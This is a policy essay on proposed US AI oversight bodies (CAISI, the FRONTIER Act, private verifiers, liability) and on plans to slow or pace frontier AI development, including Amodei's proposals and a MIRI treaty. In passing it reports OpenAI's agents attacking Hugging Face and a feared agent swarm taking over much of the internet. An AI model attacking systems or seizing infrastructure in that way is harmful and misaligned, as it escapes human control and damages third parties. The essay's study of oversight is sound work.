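Most of the bodies in AI safety bills have had less power than the word "regulator" suggests, though they have grown stronger. SB 1047's Frontier Model Division would have written guidance for developers, and the board that replaced it would have approved updates to the bill's thresholds and rules for auditors. Neither could have stopped a model's release, and SB 53 created no regulator.

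The federal government already has an AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. CAISI writes voluntary standards and tests models whose developers cooperate. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a measure to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that OpenAI's June blueprint calls for a stronger CAISI and for national rules copied from the state laws they would replace.

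Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have gone further. In June they published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which CAISI would license private verifiers. The Commerce Secretary could also set minimum standards and update key definitions by rule, according to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). On 23 July, with two more members from each party, they introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license the verifiers.

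The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

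Anthropic had none of these protections when it lost Fable. The bill would also make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not then repeat June's export controls on those grounds, though they could still try to cite others.

| Body | Could it make rules? | Who would test or audit? | Could it block a model? |
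|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division (SB 1047, February 2024) | Guidance for developers | The developer | No |
| Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047, August 2024) | It would approve new thresholds and audit rules | The developer, plus a private auditor | No |
| CAISI in 2026 | Voluntary standards only | CAISI, if the developer agrees | No |
| CAISI and the Commerce Secretary (June 2026 draft) | Yes, on minimum standards and definitions | CAISI and licensed verifiers | No, but attorneys general could seek injunctions |
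| Under Secretary and Commerce Secretary (FRONTIER Act) | Yes, within narrow limits | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Yes, for up to 90 days at a time |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill, proposed in September, would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working that month on a draft that included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

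Many of the main safety groups asked for powers without naming a new agency to hold them. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others called for the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. Objections to a new AI department therefore apply to Sanders, and objections to a licensing agency apply to Altman's 2023 testimony, but neither helps much in deciding whether an existing department should get more power. Senate Democrats were still debating their approach in late November, when one senator proposed a select committee (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026)).

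### Staff and remit

Good evidence supports the staffing objection. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to have trouble hiring enough people who understand frontier AI systems. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing power and infrastructure in a little over two hours.

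CAISI's director resigned in July after three months in the job, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November, CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

The bill the House science committee approved would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte, who wrote it, called that insufficient. He offered one amendment to raise the sum to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, then withdrew both because he couldn't yet say what the right numbers were.

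Congress set the budget and the cap, so none of this proves that a government can't hire experts. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year and allow pay above the normal federal scale. A testing office doesn't have to spend as much as the companies it tests, but it needs people who can find what those companies missed. Based on its 2026 record, CAISI would be a poor choice to decide which models the public may use.

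Dean Ball worries more about the regulator's remit. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the regulator in the original SB 1047 was "a very dangerous thing", although he accepts that somebody should oversee the leading laboratories. He expects people whose jobs are threatened by AI, such as teachers, actors and therapists, to use every power the government has. If an office already had authority over AI companies, these groups would press it to protect their jobs, and its staff would have less time to work on epidemics and cyberattacks.

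Ball's own examples suggest that interest groups don't need such an office. Nevada and Illinois barred chatbots from providing mental health services, which he thinks was meant to protect therapists, and their legislatures did this without an AI agency. Lawmakers can also make an agency's remit hard to stretch. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. A shortage of human teachers would be difficult to fit into that definition.

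The June draft is looser, since CAISI's tasks would include helping to develop tools that detect AI-generated content, which has little to do with catastrophe. But the pressure on CAISI so far has come not from trade unions but from the White House, to which its staff now informally report. Ball's general point holds up better than his prediction about who would apply the pressure.

### Ball's case against deciding early

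His argument about path dependency would apply even to a well-staffed agency with a narrow remit. Lawmakers who act early have to guess what the problem will be. They then choose tools that suit the guess and give those tools to an institution designed for an earlier technology, and these choices are hard to undo.

Ball's main example of an unknown problem is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Developers might achieve it by letting a model process far more text at once, which would barely change how it is governed. Or they might build models that constantly update their own parameters, which would bring different risks. He also points out that the EU's AI Act, SB 1047, Biden's executive order and the AI Action Plan he drafted all failed to mention children's safety. Parents later sued over chatbots' conversations with suicidal teenagers.

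He makes an exception where the threat is well defined. Mathematicians have good reason to think that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so he supports government standards for replacing it in advance. He treats parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity similarly.

Advocates have anticipated the problem better than this argument suggests. SB 1047's critical harms included cyberattacks and serious crimes by models with little human oversight, and two years later OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The hack was nowhere near a mass-casualty event, and nobody has shown that SB 1047 would have prevented it, but it was the kind of harm the bill's drafters were worried about. They did miss the harm to children, as Ball says.

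Ball's own forecasts also suggest that waiting is risky. After OpenAI's o1 appeared, about a month after SB 1047's last amendments, he decided that the risks were closer than he had thought. He predicted in the interview that existing methods could solve the Riemann hypothesis, and AI helped prove it in November 2026. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that a government that waits until it understands the problem clearly may have no time left to build anything, and said it could instead start early and learn from its mistakes. Ball answered that democratic governments are meant to react, and that 60 or 70 percent confidence in a view of the future isn't enough to impose it on everyone.

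Ball was right about regulatory tools. He warned that compute thresholds would "age really poorly", and Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 showed how poorly. The thresholds have also been path dependent, much as he described. The figure of 10^26 operations outlasted the executive order that introduced it and is now in the FRONTIER Act too. That bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower it as training gets cheaper.

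Yet elected legislators, not an agency, fixed that number in law. An expert body with power over the definition could have corrected it faster. Ball's two worries therefore call for opposite remedies. Wide discretion lets a regulator correct early mistakes but also expand its remit, and a tightly written statute prevents both.

Ball's point about institutions is his most speculative. He expects advanced AI to change how government itself works, so he sees little sense in extending old agencies to govern it. He would first find out which new institutional designs become possible. CAISI's troubles support his low opinion of existing agencies. But in June 2026 officials turned to export controls because they had nothing better, so delaying a new institution left the decisions to old ones that had no rules for making them. Within days, Ball himself asked Congress for a statute.

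### Auditors instead of officials

Ball's preferred new design is private governance, which draws on the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed for AI when both worked at OpenAI. Elected officials set the outcome they want, such as a very low risk that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. The government then licenses several private organizations to work out how to test for that outcome. Each developer chooses one of these organizations. Officials supervise the organizations and can take away their licences. Ball said he was about 65 to 70 percent happy with the idea.

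He would add a practice from bank supervision. An examiner who sees something legal but worrying can issue a "matter requiring attention" and return after six months to see what the bank has done. An AI verifier could do the same with a weak safeguard long before it amounted to a violation.

Fathom, a non-profit that Ball has advised, promotes this model. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made participation voluntary and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The law that Newsom signed in 2026 starts smaller, with working groups on standards. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

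The obvious weakness is auditor shopping, since a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier will tend to prefer a lenient one, and verifiers know it. The market would also be tiny. If five developers needed a verifier and three verifiers shared them, the average client would bring in 60 percent of a verifier's revenue. Most verifiers would hesitate to fail a client that important. Lorica recalls that banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and many shaky securities got top grades. He would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

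Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting verifiers compete on method while the government can revoke the licence of one whose work "does not hold up in the field". That approach works where failures are common and small. Faulty wiring, for example, starts enough fires to damage a careless testing laboratory's reputation. But a verifier that overlooks a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe will probably look competent for years, and revoking its licence after the catastrophe would be too late. To catch bad work before then, officials would have to repeat some of the tests themselves, so they would still need the experts whom critics doubt they can hire.

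The two federal proposals differ in how they treat careless verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June draft would make verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Immunity might attract more organizations to the business, but it removes one of their best reasons to be careful. The summary of the July bill lists no such immunity. The bill would prohibit material misrepresentations in verifiers' reports and require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how independent verifiers are from the AI industry.

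Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research centre, criticised the whole idea in May 2026. He accepts that it has appeal and that, in simulations, verification seems to push companies to deal with underlying problems. But he argues that verifiers need licences, access to secret systems, and the authority to compel disclosure and withdraw certificates. Because all of this requires the state's backing, he says, the scheme rearranges government oversight instead of replacing it. He is right. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an under secretary makes rules for the verifiers.

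His objection to supervising whole systems applies to verifiers too, and he adds that every change to a system could trigger a new certification. His argument is less convincing against the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough. But under the bill, mitigation is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the same model meets that standard.

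### Suing afterwards

David Sacks and others would rely more on courts. Somebody who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. No official has to predict the harm. Ball values this flexibility. He notes that OpenAI began to introduce parental controls after the lawsuits over teenagers, without any new law requiring them, while social media companies, which a federal statute shields from many such claims, resisted for years.

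Suing over an epidemic would be much harder. The families would have to trace the pathogen to its maker and the maker's knowledge to a particular model. The developer could reply that the same information was available elsewhere, that the attacker had bypassed its safeguards, or that the laboratory work mattered more than the advice. Ball expects such a case to take years and cost millions of dollars. If another company had built a product on the model, the court would also have to decide which company was at fault.

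Even a certain victory in court wouldn't give the company enough reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion could halve a 1 percent chance of causing an epidemic that does $20 trillion of damage:

Expected saving to the public: 0.005 × $20 trillion = $100 billion

Expected saving to the company: 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

The precaution is worth taking at any cost up to $100 billion, but the threat of lawsuits justifies spending only $5 billion on it. If victims could prove causation only half the time, the second figure would drop to $2.5 billion. Compulsory insurance might narrow the gap, but Lorica doubts that insurers could price a risk with so little history.

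Ball concedes that damages beyond a company's balance sheet are "the canonical argument for regulation", and says research is mixed on whether liability deters such disasters. He also thinks liability can do harm, and blames it for driving vaccine makers out of the United States in the 1970s, because they had to pay for rare injuries but earned only part of what vaccines were worth to the public. He still wants liability during the current period of uncertainty, along with published safety plans, which help a court decide how careful a company was.

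The critics' two substitutes, verification and lawsuits, also conflict. A legal defence for certified developers encourages them to accept verification, but it does so by weakening the lawsuits that are supposed to discipline them. If the verifier is lenient, the public loses both protections. Sacks's complaint about replacing product liability with an approval process is fair against any such defence, but it doesn't apply to the June draft, which expressly keeps common-law remedies, or to the FRONTIER Act, which preserves generally applicable laws.

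### Are the evaluators partisan?

In September 2026 critics turned their criticism to the people who might do the verifying. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI evaluators to the researchers and officials who tried to limit disinformation on social media, a field the group considers a censorship industry. The group fears that evaluators inside AI companies would gain influence over what models output and who may use them.

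Its main target is METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do on their own. The group calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator and objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. It also notes that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets more than half its money from the federal government. The group also describes Aviv Ovadya, who suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts in 2021 and joined an advisory committee for an OpenAI grant programme in 2023.

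This evidence is mostly about the views and associates of particular people. Readers can't tell from someone's opinion on immigration whether a test of hacking ability was sound, and the article's case against METR includes no example of a result that politics distorted. In 2025 METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, a result that an organization trying to exaggerate the power of AI would be unlikely to publish.

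The fear about speech is better founded. Ball, who wants more oversight of catastrophic risks, says the Biden administration put bias and misinformation in the same safety agenda as biological weapons, which turned many people on the right against the whole agenda. The FRONTIER Act separates these issues, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include offensive or misleading answers. The June draft also orders a study of government pressure on AI companies to limit expression.

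METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts free computing credits. These rules are evidence against the suggestion that it works for the laboratories, and they are stricter than either federal proposal, under which developers would hire their own verifiers.

METR's reliance on companies for access is a bigger threat to its independence. Lorica reports that Anthropic has voluntarily given METR researchers access much like an employee's, but Anthropic can withdraw it. That gives an evaluator a reason to be gentle with the company, which is the opposite of what the Foundation for Freedom Online fears. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right to see unredacted records at any time. This would make them less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but it would also make them the kind of official referees the foundation objects to.

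## Can AI development be slowed, and who would gain?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published a plan to slow AI development. Its first step was Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research, also supported a coordinated slowdown that day, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. Proposals for a slowdown range from a 14-day wait to a halt that could last decades, though many opponents talk as if safety advocates had a single campaign to stop AI.

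### What each proposal would stop

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which more than 31,000 people signed, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It asked them to spend that time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

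The institute's 2025 statement, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition with no end date, but only on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. It does not specify how governments would enforce the prohibition.

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, worked out in detail how to enforce limits on AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban's limit is a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, and training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as many operations as the ban would allow.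 Members would also prohibit research into better general-purpose AI. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition by AI company staff, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people had signed it by 29 July, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". Romoser and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe the petition as an endorsement of a coordinated slowdown, though some signatories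 do want one. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, added the comment, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni after the company fired all three. Amodei made it the theme of two essays. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He also wrote that pacing "does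 not mean halting model training or technical progress".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
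4. A speed limit applies to AI that improves AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. The government paces the frontier as a whole.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes some details of how Amodei's proposal would work. The government could block internal training and use as well as releases, which would give it more control over labs' internal work than the testing framework Anthropic published in June. Amodei would stop models that reach set capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

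Anthropic also announced a voluntary version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This period could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed its next large pretraining run by six weeks.

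| Proposal | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| MIRI researchers' treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Potentially decades |
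| Staff petition, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No period |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model to improve AI, and any training or release that the government blocks as too dangerous | 60 to 90 days at first for the wait |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | AI research and development | Until the United States and China agree on a slowdown, or talks fail |

### Does the movement want to stop AI?

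In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to automate AI research very soon, publicly disagreed the next day. Eli Lifland wrote for the group that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants more than that, compares AI developers to someone who is driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and needs to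 stop. Amodei's September plan looked to him like slowing to 50. Häggström changed that figure to 85 after he read about the 14 days, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

The claim that safety advocates want to stop AI is true of Häggström and, for frontier development, of the MIRI researchers. It is true of Lifland only if a pause with a planned exit counts as stopping. It is false of Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down in 2026, who opposes a pause. The text that 1,200 company employees signed does not call for stopping AI either.

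Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Critics arguing with Amodei therefore have a reason to take the stricter proposals seriously too, because someone who supports pacing could easily come to support a halt after deciding the problem is harder than it looked. Amodei himself says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

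His current plan is a long way from that. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait on every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks would cause a delay of only two or three days.

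Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of about three for a 60-day wait to add even one extra year. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, and his other principles might cause further delay. Still, "too little to achieve his own goal" describes what he has specified so far much better than "a plan to stop AI" does.

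### Would China carry on?

President Trump's main objection to slowing AI development is that the United States would lose its lead. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins with AI wins" to reporters in Ireland on 13 September.

People who want a halt largely accept the objection that competitors would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but everyone else continued, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want a treaty that nearly every country joins. The objection is decisive against a long American halt with no foreign agreement. But of the groups discussed here, only Lifland's would start a halt without an agreement, and it would give up if China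 refused to negotiate.

The size of the United States' lead determines how much it could slow AI development alone without falling behind, and two recent comparisons suggest very different leads. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A month later, Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was only three months behind the best closed models on the market.

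Suppose that computing power were the only thing holding Chinese developers back. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with 7 percent of the compute would need this long to reach the same ability:

3^t = 1 ÷ 0.07, so t ≈ 2.4 years

Even at the sixfold rate in the *Rosetta Stone* estimate of December 2025, it would take about 1.5 years, but the actual lag is only three months. One reason is that training a single model doesn't take the world's largest data centre. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform in 100 days at typical efficiency. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models. Raschka compared only models that people can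 use. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so their lead may be longer than three months when those are counted.

The two figures therefore matter for different dangers. The short lag means that China would soon match today's American models if American companies stopped, so a halt would do little to keep those abilities from hostile governments or criminals. The gap in computing power matters more for who would win a race in which AI does the research, because automated researchers and their experiments both need chips. A country short of chips can copy the leader quickly but struggle to overtake it. However, comparing two data centres doesn't establish each country's total computing power, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

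Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay, which is longer than the United States' three-month lead over China. Even a modest slowdown could therefore lose the United States its lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all and their progress didn't depend on copying American models. Both conditions are doubtful, but Amodei should have to explain why they don't hold before he asks Congress for a wait of 90 days or more.

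Amodei's answer is mostly to slow China as well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he considers the American lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that he backs three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Slowing China might lengthen the lead, but it makes his third step, an agreement with China, harder to reach. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed comments from Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China (*US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China*, Sputnik International, 2026). State media are a poor guide to what the Chinese government would accept in private, but the experts have read Amodei correctly here, since he says openly that he wants to preserve the American lead.

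Trump's own argument is weaker than the general one. On 26 September he said that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and gave this as a reason not to slow down or cooperate. But a country with a large lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, so the short lag that Raschka measured would have supported his argument better.

### Could anyone check?

An agreement with China would be worth little if either side could cheat without being caught. Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance by tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips, and inspectors would watch how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

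Some arithmetic shows why they chose such a low limit. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them manage 6.4 × 10^15. A cheat with a hidden cluster of that size would need this long to reach the banned level:

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about 5 years

That is slow enough for inspectors to have a good chance of catching it. But even if training methods improved only threefold a year, after two years training an equally capable model would take a ninth of the operations, and the hidden cluster could finish in about 200 days. After a few more years, a treaty that counted chips would have to cover ordinary computers. The MIRI researchers therefore also want to ban some research, although they write that they aren't excited about the prospect.

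Under a treaty to halt AI development, research would be much harder to monitor than chips. The treaty's proponents suggest interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and think it helps that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a government that wanted to cheat could still put 50 of those people in a building and forbid them to talk. Monitoring might uncover a large secret data centre, but it couldn't reliably uncover a research advance. Critics are right that nobody has shown how to verify a halt lasting decades, and verification gets harder the longer countries wait to start.

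A waiting period inside the United States would be much easier to verify. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could check the logs to see which model the researchers used. Amodei points out that banks already work with resident supervisors. This would not help with Chinese companies unless their government let outsiders in, and he accepts that verifying an authoritarian government's compliance would be a serious challenge.

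### Where does self-improvement begin?

Critics of a speed limit also object that nobody can define AI self-improvement in law. Amodei concedes that it is a spectrum, from models writing code that filters training data, which AI companies have had them do for years, to a model building its successor with no human involved. Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code in June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so a rule against using AI to help build AI would close the company.

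The waiting period avoids some of this difficulty. It restricts the newest model but lets researchers use older ones, so lawmakers don't have to decide how much automation is too much. They still have to define a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could train a series of slightly better models and say that none of them met the definition. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every model in such a series.

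The purpose of the work is also hard to define. If an engineer uses a new model to repair the software that runs experiments, the repair helps safety research and capabilities research equally. Companies already sort their spending in a similar way to claim tax credits for research, and they argue with the tax authorities about borderline cases. A speed limit would cause the same kind of disputes, with much more money at stake. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research. This is easier to measure, but somebody would still have to separate the computing power used for research from that used to serve customers.

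The objection is more damaging to a ban on superintelligence. Dean Ball complained in October 2025 that nobody could turn the institute's statement into workable policy. The MIRI researchers avoid this problem by limiting operations and chips, which inspectors can count, but their rule also covers many harmless models, including some in use since 2024.

### Who would hold the power?

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, fears the government that would enforce limits on AI more than he fears AI itself. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that people's default answer to every existential risk is world government. For AI, he said, this would mean a state that controls all the computers and logs every keystroke, and he wondered whether that would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Thiel also makes the argument in Christian terms,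 saying that an Antichrist could take power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising safety.

Ball made a secular version of the argument in a November 2025 debate on superintelligence with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. He worries that a global ban would need a global enforcer, and that the governments in charge would end up controlling the technology themselves.

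Both men could cite the MIRI treaty to support their arguments. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Inspectors would have physical access to chips, officials would track researchers, and members could go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project that defied the ban. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a single, globally monitored project to develop AI, which is close to the monopoly Ball fears.

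Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of the treaty, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit the risk of abuse with narrow legal powers, publicity and control by several countries. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research without having become world dictatorships.

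That precedent is only partly reassuring, because few people ever wanted a reactor at home, while hundreds of millions own computers. The arithmetic above shows how a failing research ban would push inspectors towards checking those computers. But Thiel compares a halt with a world in which power stays dispersed. If superintelligence arrives soon and a handful of executives or officials control it, power will be concentrated even without a halt. Anyone who doubts that AI will become that powerful should find Thiel's argument persuasive. Ball expects superintelligence, so he also needs to argue that many competing developers would keep one another in check.

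Neither man's argument is a strong objection to a 60-day wait. An American agency that could extend the wait at its discretion would have considerable power over a few companies, and the Fable affair showed how officials can misuse such power, but the agency wouldn't need to monitor anyone's keystrokes.

### What delay costs

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and compared the resulting preventable deaths to murder. Amodei also believes that slowing AI would lead to deaths. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

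Some rough numbers help here. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that a 60-day wait delays this by Gould and Bostock's 126 days:

30 million × 126 ÷ 365 ≈ 10 million lives

10 million ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ 0.13 percent

On these assumptions, the delay would lead to 10 million deaths. That is a terrible loss, but the delay would still be justified if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.13 percentage points, even counting only people alive today. By the same method, a 20-year halt would lead to 600 million deaths and would have to lower the chance by more than 7 points. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent, as many of the people the MIRI researchers cite do, could accept that if the halt removed most of the danger, but someone who puts it at 1 percent could not.

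The calculation probably overstates the deaths from delay, because existing models and specialised medical systems could prevent many of them during a slowdown. But it also leaves out lost income, which causes deaths in poor countries. It mainly shows that Andreessen's argument is strong against a long halt but weak against a short wait, unless the danger is close to zero. He thinks it is, so his underlying disagreement with Amodei is about the size of the risk.

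Investors would feel a slowdown sooner. Roughly 40 percent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. A fall in share prices could cut off funding for medicines and factories.

### Who would gain?

Critics on the left and right note that Anthropic, the company asking for a slowdown, is ahead. The political scientist Dave Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial racing is dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei's September essay gives some support to the suspicion that a slowdown would benefit Anthropic. He promises that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if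 everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead.

Anthropic's version of the speed limit covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company in second place could use its own new model for research immediately and catch up. A legally required wait with the same scope would hurt the leader most. Chinese developers would also gain if it didn't bind them. A general slowdown would most benefit companies that already have a strong model and little prospect of a better one soon.

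David Sacks's complaint about antitrust law applies to the second step of the September plan. Antitrust law generally exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government help. Companies would not need an antitrust waiver if Congress imposed a waiting period on all of them. Sacks had also objected to an approval process that replaced product liability. Amodei met that objection in November when he wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that regulation should not weaken liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

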